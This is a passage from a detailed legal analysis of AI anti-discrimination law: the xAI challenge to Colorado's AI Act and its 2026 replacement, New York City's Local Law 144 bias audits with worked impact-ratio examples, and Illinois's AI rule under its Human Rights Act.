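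These replies are more convincing for a scoring program than for a general chatbot. When a recruiter asks Grok to summarize a résumé, it produces ordinary prose that may determine who gets an interview. A court would have had to decide whether such a summary is more like a newspaper article or a test score.

A court had already refused, in an early ruling, to block a California law that xAI challenged, which makes developers publish information about their training data, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). Colorado could have cited that decision to defend its own disclosure requirements, although California's law does not require developers to take any steps against discrimination.

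### Equal protection and the diversity exemption

The Fourteenth Amendment bars states from denying anyone the equal protection of the laws, and courts apply their strictest test to laws that classify people by race. xAI mainly challenged the exemption for systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

xAI argued that the exemption would protect a developer that built racial preferences into its model, while a developer whose neutral model produced unequal results would risk a penalty of $20,000 per violation. It relied on *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected race-conscious university admissions. xAI pointed out that Colorado's legislators had made no findings of past discrimination and had set no point at which the preferences would end. It also objected to the choice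 of groups, arguing that a company could favor people with almost any listed trait, including people who had never suffered discrimination, while the list left out the poor.

The exemption's text supports this argument less than xAI suggested. Colorado did not require anyone to give preferences. A general chatbot like Grok could hardly meet the exemption's sole-purpose condition, and the exemption probably did not cover preferences in the final choice anyway. A court could also have struck down the exemption and kept the twelve named classes, because Colorado law presumes that the valid parts of a statute survive.

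xAI does have some case law on its side. In *MD/DC/DE Broadcasters Association v. FCC* (2001), a federal appeals court struck down a rule that pressed broadcasters to recruit more women and members of minorities as applicants, even though it left them free to hire whom they wanted. Colorado could distinguish that case because it applied no such pressure. It merely declined to penalize companies that chose to recruit more widely.

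The federal government's main argument would apply even without the diversity exemption. Its lawyers wrote that deployers would have to look for unequal results and, out of fear of liability, adjust their systems until the gaps disappeared, "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness". On this argument, the state would in effect be pushing companies to take race into account. When it announced the case, the Justice Department (2026) objected to both the duty to prevent unintended disparate impact and the exemption.

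The department makes the same objection to disparate-impact liability in general, and the Supreme Court has not fully resolved it. Justice Scalia wrote in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that the court would sooner or later have to decide whether such liability is compatible with equal protection. In 2015 the court upheld disparate-impact liability in housing.

Colorado could reply that a company can often narrow a gap without considering anyone's race, for instance by dropping a variable that does not predict job performance. Even if the department had won completely, the court might have struck down only part of the definition. Courts review laws that classify people by age or disability much more leniently than laws that classify them by race, so the duty to protect older and disabled applicants could have survived.

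### What replaced the definition

The legislature acted before the court could rule. In March 2026, a working group convened by Polis had published a draft that omitted the duty to mitigate algorithmic discrimination, but no legislator had introduced it when xAI sued. Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 on May 14 (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*, 2026), 35 days after the lawsuit began.

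Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* does not list protected classes, define algorithmic discrimination, or require developers or deployers to prevent discrimination. Legislators also dropped the mandatory risk-management programs and impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026).

The new act instead gives people procedural rights regardless of the group they belong to, and they don't have to show that a decision was connected to race, age or another trait. A deployer must give notice before it uses an automated tool that materially influences an important decision in one of seven fields (the earlier eight minus legal services). If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the decision and the tool's role within 30 days. That person can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, to the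 extent commercially reasonable.

The new act and its repeal of the old provisions both take effect on January 1, 2027, but no clause postpones the 2024 act's duties, which were due to begin on June 30, 2026. Read literally, the new act would therefore keep the old definition in force for the second half of 2026. The National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) takes the more usual view that Colorado scrapped the 2024 model before its effective date. The difference has mattered little in practice, because only the attorney general could enforce the old act and the court order prevented him from enforcing it.

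### Who can sue, and who pays

Discrimination through AI is still illegal in Colorado wherever older law prohibits it. A section of the 2026 act covers lawsuits for "unlawful discrimination under state anti-discrimination laws" over decisions that an automated tool materially influenced. The section names the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, whose separate lists of protected groups for employment, housing and public accommodations therefore largely determine who is protected.

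A worker can therefore sue over sexual orientation, which the 2024 act covered only through its catch-all clause. She cannot sue over genetic information, which the 2024 act named, under the state's list of protected classes in employment, although she may have a federal claim. An employer cannot defend itself by blaming the software or by proving that it sent every notice the 2026 act requires.

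The section's main innovation is to divide fault between developer and deployer. Suppose an employer's screening program unlawfully rejects a woman because of her sex, and a court awards her $100,000. The court finds the developer 70 percent at fault for training the program on biased hiring records, and the employer 30 percent at fault for ignoring complaints. The developer then owes $70,000 and the employer $30,000. If the developer is bankrupt, the woman cannot collect its share from the employer unless existing law allows it.

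A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed to by contract. If an employer buys a program for scheduling shifts and uses its scores to decide promotions, the developer is not liable under this section.

It is less clear whether the section allows lawsuits against developers that would have failed before. It states that a developer "may be held liable", but the act creates no new private right to sue, and Colorado's employment discrimination law applies mainly to employers. On one reading, a worker with a claim against her employer can now add the developer as a defendant. On another, she must show that the developer itself broke the discrimination law, for instance by aiding the employer's discrimination. The section's references to violations of "existing law" favor the second reading, but under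 that reading the section would do little more than divide liability between the employer and the developer.

Developers and their customers cannot freely shift that cost by contract. Software contracts often include an indemnity clause, in which one company promises to cover another's legal losses. The 2026 act voids such a clause if it would protect a developer or deployer from liability for its own part in discrimination that violates Colorado law. The developer in the example could not use one to make the employer reimburse its $70,000.

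As an exception, a clause protecting the developer remains valid if the customer used the tool in a way the developer had not intended, marketed or agreed to, and the developer had supplied the documentation the act requires. Both companies may also buy insurance against discrimination claims.

### A worker with limited English

The 2026 act mentions people with limited English proficiency only in its rule that notices must be reasonably accessible to them and to people with disabilities.

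Suppose a Spanish-speaking warehouse packer in Aurora applies to become a forklift driver, a job that requires little English. Her employer uses an AI tool that scores recorded interviews partly on English fluency, and her low score leads to her rejection. The table compares her position under the two acts.

| Question | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Is limited English a protected class? | Yes, but the word "unlawful" made the effect uncertain | No |
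| Must the employer check the tool for discrimination? | Yes, through reasonable care and, for most employers, yearly assessments | No |
| Can she ask for a human to review the rejection? | Yes, if technically feasible | Yes, if commercially reasonable |
| Who enforces the act's own duties? | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Can she sue for discrimination? | Only under other laws | Only under other laws, with fault divided between employer and developer in state-law cases |

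If she sued, she would have to show under either act that the fluency score amounted to discrimination by national origin or ancestry.

The 2026 act may make it easier for her to find evidence, because the employer must explain the tool's role in a notice she can reasonably understand. But the right to correct data does not extend to scores or predictions, and the human reviewer may apply the same fluency standard. Her greater loss is that Colorado's AI law no longer requires the employer to look for the problem before rejecting her.

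### The rules and the remaining lawsuit

The Colorado Department of Law adopted rules under the 2026 act on November 19, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The rules become final 20 days after publication. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that, a week after the adoption, the attorney general still had to issue a formal opinion on them.

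The adopted rules treat loan servicing and debt collection as financial services. A borrower can therefore have rights under the act when a program denies them a repayment plan, as well as when it denies them a loan.

The act covers employees, job applicants who live in Colorado, and anyone whom a company doing business in Colorado is evaluating for an opportunity there. Someone from another state who applies for a job in Denver may therefore be covered, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), which discusses the department's draft of October 6. In a letter accompanying the draft, the department took the view that the act does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). On that view, if a county's software denies someone food assistance, that person has no rights under the act, even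 though public benefits are one of the seven fields it covers.

The October draft also presumed that a tool had materially influenced a decision if a manager saw the tool's score and made a decision that matched it, unless the employer proved otherwise. This presumption could matter in discrimination cases because a worker has to establish the same kind of influence before a court can divide fault between employer and developer.

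The court order of April 27 also covers the 2026 act. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to request an injunction, and it may amend its complaint. Its arguments about the list and the diversity exemption would no longer apply, but it could still object to the required notices. The order restrains only the attorney general, so from January 1, 2027, a worker can bring a claim under the Anti-Discrimination Act and ask the court to divide fault, even while the state cannot enforce the duties to notify her and review her case.

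## New York City's bias audit: categories borrowed from a federal form

Colorado's definition never took effect, but New York City has enforced a narrower law on hiring software since July 5, 2023. Local Law 144, which New York City (2021) enacted in December 2021, covers "automated employment decision tools", programs whose score, classification or recommendation substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

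The law makes employers measure unequal results for certain groups, and its list determines which groups appear in a published table. It does not itself prohibit discrimination. The City Human Rights Law and other older statutes already do that, and they determine who can sue.

### Nine categories

Local Law 144 does not name the groups that a bias audit must cover. It requires the auditor to test a tool's disparate impact on "persons of any component 1 category" that employers must report under the Civil Rights Act, and it cites section 1602.7 of the federal employment regulations. That section requires larger employers to file the EEO-1 report but does not list the categories either, which appear only on the form and in its instructions.

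"Component 1" is the part of the form where employers count their employees by sex, race, ethnicity and type of job. According to the EEOC's July 2026 proposed rule to abolish the report, the agency added a second component, on pay, in 2016 and later dropped it because of the burden on employers.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. Its 2023 rule, which appears in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*, repeats the cross-reference, but its sample tables show the groups. There are two sex categories, male and female, and seven categories of race and ethnicity:

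- Hispanic or Latino
- White
- Black or African American
- Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander
- Asian
- Native American or Alaska Native
- Two or more races

The last six categories exclude anyone who is Hispanic or Latino. A Black applicant from a Dominican family who identifies as Hispanic therefore counts only as Hispanic, so her result does not affect the figures for Black applicants.

The department's rule requires calculations only by sex, race and ethnicity, although "any component 1 category," read literally, would also include the form's ten job categories, such as sales workers. The EEOC once let employers report non-binary employees. It withdrew that option in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *EEOC Proposes Rescinding Employer Data Reporting Requirements* (2026). The optional entry was probably never part of the audit, because the city's law covers only categories that employers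 must report. An auditor would presumably count a non-binary applicant among people of unknown sex.

The city borrowed the form's categories but not its size limit. Private employers generally file the EEO-1 report only if they have at least 100 employees, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026). A company with 20 employees does not file it but still needs an audit if it uses a covered tool in the city.

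### Selection rates and impact ratios

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. If 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 get an interview, their rate is 40 percent. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio, so the group with the highest rate has a ratio of 1.00.

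The auditor must do this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the combinations of the two, which the rule calls intersectional categories. Two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories make fourteen combinations. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, 100 from each of four groups, and a screening tool selects 50 Black men, 30 Black women, 40 white men and 50 white women.

| Comparison | Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
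|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Men | 200 | 90 | 45% | 1.00 |
| Sex | Women | 200 | 80 | 40% | 0.89 |
| Race | White | 200 | 90 | 45% | 1.00 |
| Race | Black | 200 | 80 | 40% | 0.89 |
| Combined | Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Combined | White women | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Combined | White men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.80 |
| Combined | Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.60 |

The gap looks modest in the ratios for sex and race, but Black women are selected at only 60 percent of the rate for Black men and white women. The high rate for Black men raises the average for Black applicants, and the high rate for white women raises the average for women. Readers of the summary could not find this problem without the combined table. In its second draft of the rule, in December 2022, the department clarified that auditors must calculate the combinations separately.

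Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median. In the department's example, a tool scores 92 men and 76 women for "culture fit". The scoring rate is 54.3 percent for men and 44.7 percent for women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82.

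The median is a poor test when an employer interviews only the highest scorers. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The women's ratio is 1.00. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only them, no woman gets an interview. An auditor who tests the scores would miss this unless they also test the interview invitations as selections.

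### Applicants the ratios leave out

An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if the group makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The published summary must then explain the omission and give the number of applicants in the group and their selection or scoring rate, so a reader could still calculate the missing ratio.

The department's example of a résumé-screening tool shows why it allowed this. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79, the lowest in the table. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90. Three of the fourteen combined groups in the example fall below the 2 percent threshold. In groups this small, a low ratio may be due to chance, but real discrimination is also hard to detect.

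Every calculation leaves out people who do not state their sex or race, and the summary reports only how many there are. In the same example, they number 250, about 9 percent of everyone the tool assessed. The employer cannot guess a person's race from a surname or a photograph, because the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, rules out inferred data. This spares applicants from wrong guesses, but if people who withhold this information do worse than others, the ratios will make the tool look fairer than it is.

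An audit may also combine the data of several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer that has already used the tool can rely on such an audit only if it contributed its own data. Suppose one employer selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and another selects 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women. In the combined data, 45 percent of each sex are selected and the ratio is 1.00, even though the first employer selects women at half the rate of men.

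If there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data. The department requires only an explanation of where the test data came from, and it has not defined statistical significance.

### No pass mark

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The department says in its published answers that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer in the example above could publish the ratio of 0.60 for Black women and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144. The city can fine employers up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones if they use a tool without an audit or the required notices.

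The department designed its calculations to match the EEOC's 1978 guidelines on hiring tests, but the city did not adopt the guidelines' threshold. Under those guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact. In the example, the white men's ratio is exactly 0.80 and the Black women's is far below it.

A low ratio does not prove unlawful discrimination, which is one reason to avoid a pass mark. A comment in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that even the ratios alone treat differences between groups as bias. A typing test for court reporters may produce a gap between groups and still measure exactly what the job requires, but an audit summary need not cover whether a tool predicts job performance.

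A tool with perfect ratios can also be useless or unfair. For example, a program that picks applicants at random would have nearly perfect ratios in a large enough audit.

### The longer list in the City Human Rights Law

New York City's general law against employment discrimination, the City Human Rights Law, is much broader than the audit. Its main employment provision names sixteen characteristics and covers perceived as well as actual membership in a group.

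| Protected class in the City Human Rights Law | What the bias audit measures |
|---|---|
| Race, color | Seven categories of race and ethnicity |
| Gender, including gender identity and expression | Male and female |
| National origin | Hispanic or Latino origin only |
| Age, creed, disability | Nothing |
| Marital status, partnership status, caregiver status | Nothing |
| Sexual orientation, sexual and reproductive health decisions | Nothing |
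| Uniformed service, immigration or citizenship status | Nothing |
| Height, weight | Nothing |

Other provisions of the same law restrict the use of criminal records, credit history and unemployment against applicants, but the audit does not test for these either.

Even for race, the audit covers fewer groups than the law protects. The federal form classifies people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as white, so a tool could reject most Arab applicants and only slightly lower the selection rate for white applicants. In its proposal to abolish the form, the EEOC similarly objects that the categories allow a comparison between Asian and white employees but not between Koreans and Indians, although Title VII protects both. According to the form's instructions, its categories "do not control who is protected" by Title VII.

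The bill that council members introduced in February 2020 would have had auditors assess a tool's predicted compliance with the employment section of the City Human Rights Law, which lists more protected groups than the federal form. The council replaced that wording with the reference to the federal form before it passed the bill. Under the original wording, the audit would probably have extended to height and weight once the city made them protected classes in 2023.

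### Why age and disability go untested

The audit leaves out age and disability because its categories come from the EEO-1 report, which leaves them out. The EEOC created the report in 1966 to enforce Title VII, which covers neither. Congress later allowed the agency to require reports under the Americans with Disabilities Act and the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, but the agency never did so, according to its July 2026 proposal. The form and the audit also leave out religion, although Title VII protects it.

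The best-known American lawsuit over hiring software concerns age. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to process job applications. He said he had applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's system and every employer had turned him down. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley claimed the software disadvantages applicants by race, age and disability, which Workday denies.

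In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let the disparate-impact claims in *Mobley v. Workday* go forward. She accepted that a software company could be liable as an agent of employers who hand it part of their hiring decisions. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Applicants aged 40 or over could ask to join if they had applied through Workday's system since September 2020 and had not received a recommendation. In this preliminary ruling, she did not decide whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

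A New York City audit could not have confirmed or refuted the age claim. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 applicants under 40 but only 50 of 200 older ones. Suppose also that both age groups have the same mix of sexes and races, and that selection rates within each age group don't differ by sex or race. Every ratio the employer publishes would then be 1.00, even though the tool selects older applicants at half the rate of younger ones.

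Older applicants can still sue. Two federal appeals courts have held that the federal age statute lets employees, but not outside applicants, bring disparate-impact claims, though other courts disagree. The City Human Rights Law avoids that dispute because it covers applicants and allows disparate-impact claims. It also does not limit age protection to people over 40. But the city's audit will not include the age data an applicant would need.

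### The case for a short list, and the objections

The strongest reason for the short list is that many employers already ask applicants for their sex, race and ethnicity on a standard form, and auditors can use the answers. Few employers ask about religion or sexual orientation, and many applicants would refuse to answer. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally forbids employers from asking about a disability before making a job offer, with exceptions such as voluntary surveys for affirmative action.

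A ratio is also a poor way to measure bias against disabled people. A tool that analyzes speech may reject people who stutter while treating wheelchair users like everyone else. A single rate for all disabled applicants would mostly hide that harm, and separate rates for each condition would often be based on only a few people. Individual adjustments can help more. The city requires the notice to candidates to explain how to request a reasonable accommodation under other laws, or an alternative selection process if the employer offers one.

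Any longer list of categories would create a problem with small groups. If auditors added just two age groups and a yes-or-no question on disability to the existing combinations, the fourteen groups would become 56. Many would fall below the 2 percent line, and employers would have to hold more sensitive information about people they reject.

These reasons are weakest for age, since an auditor can often estimate it from graduation dates or work history, and almost everyone belongs to a large age group. The department currently bans inferred data, including such estimates, but the city could write a different rule for age or ask applicants for an age range. Auditors could also test for age separately from sex and race, which would add two rows to the table instead of dozens.

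An auditor could also test a tool without data on real applicants, by submitting pairs of résumés that differ only in a gap for childcare or a reference to a mosque and comparing the scores. This would show whether the tool responds to signs of caregiver status or religion, and no applicant would have to answer a personal question.

Under the law, the audit "shall include but not be limited to" the categories borrowed from the federal form, so an auditor may add others, such as age. But the employer or the tool's vendor usually pays for the audit and has little reason to request more. A summary without figures on age may also falsely reassure readers who take "bias audit" to mean a test for every kind of bias.

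### From a published ratio to a lawsuit

Local Law 144 requires no correction, but its audit results can help an applicant who sues under another law. On December 19, 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that adds disparate impact to the New York State Human Rights Law. The federal government, meanwhile, has been retreating from disparate-impact enforcement. According to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the amendment largely confirms what New York courts already allowed.

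Under the amendment, a practice has a discriminatory effect if it "actually or predictably results in a disparate impact" on a protected group. The word "predictably" makes an audit especially relevant, because an employer that published a ratio of 0.60 last year and kept using the tool will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen this year's result.

Suppose a Black woman rejected by the tool in the worked example sues the employer. She identifies the tool as the practice that harmed her and uses the published table to show that it selected 30 percent of Black women but 50 percent of Black men and of white women. With 100 people in each group, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The employer must then show business necessity, as under Title VII. According to the National Law Review, it also needs evidence that no less discriminatory practice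 would serve the same need, a burden that Title VII places on the applicant.

She would still face objections to the table. If it combines data from five employers, hers may have treated Black women well. If the auditor used invented applicants, the table shows only what the tool might do. The rates also aren't adjusted for qualifications, so the employer could argue that the groups differed in relevant experience. She could ask a court to order the employer to produce its own records, and the public table would help her justify that request.

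She also needs the court to accept Black women as a group of their own. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), a federal court refused to let Black women combine race and sex in a single claim. It rejected their sex discrimination claim because the company had hired women, though those women were white. Later courts have been more receptive. In *Frappied v. Affinity Blackjack Hotel* (2020), a federal appeals court let older women bring a disparate-impact claim under Title VII based on sex and age combined. A New York court need not follow either decision, but the city's requirement to publish intersectional ratios at least provides statistics for such a claim.

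An audit can also help an employer, since good ratios are evidence against a claim of race or sex discrimination, though not against a claim of age or disability discrimination.

### What happens if the EEO-1 report disappears

On July 21, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose abolishing the EEO-1 report and five related reports. It argued that forcing employers to sort workers by race may violate the Constitution and may tempt them to correct an imbalance by discriminating. It also called the categories arbitrary. People of Southeast Asian origin, for example, belonged to none of the minority groups on the first EEO-1 form, counted as white on two related forms in the early 1970s and moved to an Asian category in 1978.

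The EEOC can still demand such records when it investigates a particular employer. But Morgan Lewis notes that abolishing the report would remove a tool the agency has used to find disparities and guide investigations. The public would also have less information about who holds senior jobs.

The repeal is not yet in force. The EEOC received more than 2,800 comments, and its final rule is still under review at the White House. Duane Morris reported on December 4 that the text was not yet public and that the reporting requirement technically remained in place. In practice, reporting has already stopped, because the EEOC never opened a filing window for 2025 data and its authorization to collect the form expired on November 30. A lawsuit over the final rule is likely, since a federal court made the agency restore the pay component in 2019.

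For now, then, the city's cross-reference still works. Section 1602.7 remains on the books, and an unopened filing window does not repeal it.

Once a repeal takes effect, an employer could argue that the city's categories have lapsed, because Local Law 144 refers to categories that employers are "required to" report and employers would no longer have to report any. The duty to have an audit would remain, because the law separately defines an audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor. But the auditor would be free to choose which groups to test, and an audit that tested only for sex bias might satisfy the law.

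The proposal would also replace the present section 1602.7 with a provision that exempts state and local educational institutions from a record-keeping duty. If the final rule keeps this change, the city's law will cite that exemption, though a court is unlikely to conclude that the city council meant auditors to consult it.

The city's best argument is that its categories were fixed in December 2021. Local Law 144 cites section 1602.7 by number, and a legislature that cites a specific section normally adopts the text as it stood on the day of enactment. A later repeal does not change what it adopted. The Supreme Court restated this rule in *Jam*, the same decision that suggests Colorado's catch-all clause would have followed later changes in the law. *Jam* interpreted a federal statute, so it does not bind New York courts in a case about city law, but the rule is an old one that state courts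 also use.

However, the frozen section contains no categories, so a court would have to freeze the form as well. The EEOC has sometimes changed the form without amending the regulation, as when it added "two or more races" in 2005. An employer could therefore argue that the council meant to follow the form through any change, even if the EEOC abolished it. The city could reply that the form had the same nine categories in 2021 as the examples in the department's 2023 rule. That rule requires separate calculations for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the combinations.

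Freezing the categories seems more likely than letting the test lapse, because the council plainly wanted the test and freezing leaves nobody guessing which groups it covers. But courts hesitate to fine companies under an unclear law, so an employer facing a penalty would have a reasonable argument that the test had lapsed. The council could end the dispute by writing the nine categories into the law. The department might be able to write them into its rules instead, since the law does not limit the audit to the federal categories.

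Neither had done so in the city's published rules and plans. In late August 2026, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still directed employers to the 2023 rule and answers. The department's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers July 2026 to June 2027, lists no change to the hiring-tool rule, though the department can still adopt rules that are not on the agenda. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

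Colorado legislators anticipated this problem in a separate law on workforce reporting. That law requires employers to keep reporting the information in the federal forms even if the federal government stops requiring it, according to the National Law Review's *Another Rescission Mission* (2026). A similar clause in Local Law 144 would have preserved its categories.

Even if the categories survive, auditors may not have the data they need. The EEO-1 report counts employees, so auditors need other records for applicants. Many employers keep those records because of the 1978 federal guidelines. DirectEmployers (2026) noted in July 2026 that the EEO-1 proposal left the guidelines' record-keeping requirements alone, but the EEOC now plans to withdraw most of the guidelines. Duane Morris warns that collecting race and sex data without a legal mandate is now risky, because the EEOC thinks it may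 facilitate discrimination. An employer in New York could cite the city's audit as its reason for collecting the data, but that defense would weaken if the categories lapsed.

### Few published audits

Even the nine tested categories have little effect if employers do not publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers' websites for the documents that Local Law 144 requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

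The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have decided that the law did not apply to them. The department's rule makes that decision fairly easy, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a program's score and a manager's interview equal weight is outside the rule. An applicant cannot tell such an employer from one that ignores the law, so the study uses the term "null compliance" instead of calculating a rate of violations.

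In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had found one case of noncompliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints, but applicants can hardly complain about a tool if the employer never tells them about it. It received two complaints about these tools in two years.

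Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Stricter enforcement could lead more employers to publish audits, but could also lead some to give a tool's score less weight so that the law no longer applies. An employer with a poor ratio has a particular reason to do this, because the fine for a missing audit is small and a published figure can help a rejected applicant win a lawsuit.

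## Illinois: an AI rule placed inside the state's Human Rights Act

Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that discriminates, but it requires no audit. New York City requires employers to measure how their hiring software treats certain groups but lets them keep using it whatever the result.

In August 2024, Governor JB Pritzker signed House Bill 3773, which became the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804*. The act added a subsection on AI to the employment article of the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's main civil rights statute. An employer now commits a civil rights violation by using AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" because of "protected classes under this Article". The ban covers decisions from recruitment to dismissal and also forbids using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. Employers must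 also notify employees when they use AI for such decisions.

The AI rule uses the Human Rights Act's definitions as well as its list of protected classes. An employer is generally anyone with at least one employee in Illinois for 20 weeks of the year, so the rule covers many firms too small for Title VII, which applies only to employers with at least fifteen employees. The rule does not apply to landlords or lenders. It also does not mention software developers, employment agencies or labor unions, although the act's ordinary bans on discrimination cover agencies and unions.

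### Eighteen classes

The AI rule names no classes, and the act does not define "protected class", so readers have to assemble the list from two places. The main employment ban, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Civil rights violations; employment*, covers "unlawful discrimination", citizenship status, work authorization status and family responsibilities. The General Assembly's *General definitions* defines unlawful discrimination as discrimination based on any of fifteen other characteristics, whether "actual or perceived".

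| Protected class in the Illinois employment article | Position in federal employment law |
|---|---|
| Race, color, religion, sex, national origin | Title VII names them |
| Age (generally from 40), disability | Separate statutes name them |
| Pregnancy; sexual orientation, including gender identity | Title VII covers them as sex |
| Ancestry | Not named, but largely the same as race or national origin |
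| Military status | A 1994 statute covers it |
| Citizenship status | Immigration law covers citizens and some lawful immigrants |
| Work authorization status | Absent as a separate class |
| Reproductive health decisions | Absent by name; pregnancy law covers some of them |
| Family responsibilities | Absent; some cases amount to sex or disability discrimination |
| Marital status | Absent for private employers |
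| Order of protection status | Absent |
| Unfavorable military discharge | Absent |

Order of protection status covers people who have a court order against an abuser or stalker. An employer's screening tool might search court records and lower the score of anyone who appears in a domestic violence case, including a woman who obtained an order against her former husband. Federal law would give her no claim based on the order, though she could try to prove sex discrimination if the tool harms women more than men.

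The protected class "work authorization status" covers people born abroad who are not US citizens but have federal permission to work. For example, a visiting scholar's wife can have a work permit, but federal immigration law does not protect her from citizenship discrimination. Some courts have let people in her position sue under a Reconstruction-era civil rights statute. Illinois law explicitly protects her, although it does not require employers to sponsor anyone for a visa.

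Reproductive health decisions include those about contraception, fertility treatment and abortion. Federal courts have treated firing a woman for having an abortion as pregnancy discrimination, but have disagreed about contraception and infertility.

The exception for family responsibilities is the widest. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Exemptions*, employers may enforce reasonable rules on attendance, scheduling and productivity against people who care for relatives. A tool that gives every employee the same warning after five absences probably wouldn't violate the AI rule, but one that rejects a father because it predicts he will miss work to look after his children probably would.

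The Illinois list omits genetic information, which federal employment law protects. A separate Illinois statute on genetic privacy restricts how employers use this information, but that statute is not part of the employment article, so the AI rule does not cover genetic information.

### How the list grows

When legislators passed House Bill 3773 in May 2024, the employment list had sixteen protected classes. A separate act (LegiScan, *IL HB2161*, 2024) added family responsibilities and became law on the same day as the AI rule. Another act added reproductive health decisions. Both classes have been protected since January 2025, so the AI rule covered them without amendment when it took effect a year later.

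The next addition comes on January 1, 2027, when "pregnancy" will include menopause and related symptoms, according to the National Law Review's *Looking Ahead to 2027* (2026). If a warehouse then uses AI to score employees' pace and flags a woman who takes extra breaks because of hot flashes, she should be able to rely on the AI rule.

The rule refers to "this Article", the article that contains it, and the natural meaning is the article as it now reads. An employer could argue instead that the rule adopted the list as it stood in 2024, as New York City may have to argue about its own categories. That argument is weaker in Illinois because of this wording and because Illinois legislators control both the rule and the list, whereas a federal agency can abolish the form on which New York City relies. One Illinois class does depend on Congress, because the definition of citizenship status refers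 to the immigrants protected by federal immigration law "as now or hereafter amended".

Illinois protects source of income, immigration status and familial status in housing but not in employment. The AI rule does not extend these protections to hiring, because the words "this Article" limit it to the classes in the employment article. Colorado's catch-all clause left open whether classes protected only outside employment were covered.

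### Arrest and conviction records

Separate sections of the employment article protect people with criminal records, and it is unclear whether these people are among the "protected classes" for the AI rule. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Conviction record*, an employer may reject someone over a conviction only if the offense has a substantial relationship to the job or hiring the person would create an unreasonable risk. The employer must consider factors such as the time since the conviction, and must give the person at least five business days to respond before the decision becomes final. Another section restricts the use of juvenile records, sealed records and arrests that did not lead to a conviction.

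The Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Jurisdiction Chart* and the Illinois Human Rights Commission's *Your Rights Under the Illinois Human Rights Act* list both kinds of record as protected classes. But the chart uses the term loosely, since it also includes sexual harassment and retaliation, which are kinds of conduct.

The statute's wording gives some support to the agencies' view. Legislators referred to classes under the whole article instead of repeating the narrower list in the main employment ban. However, the two sections restrict the use of a document and do not mention a class of people. The act's general definitions also omit the conviction section from the provisions that can create a civil rights violation, but this is probably an oversight, because under the section itself, breaking it is a civil rights violation.

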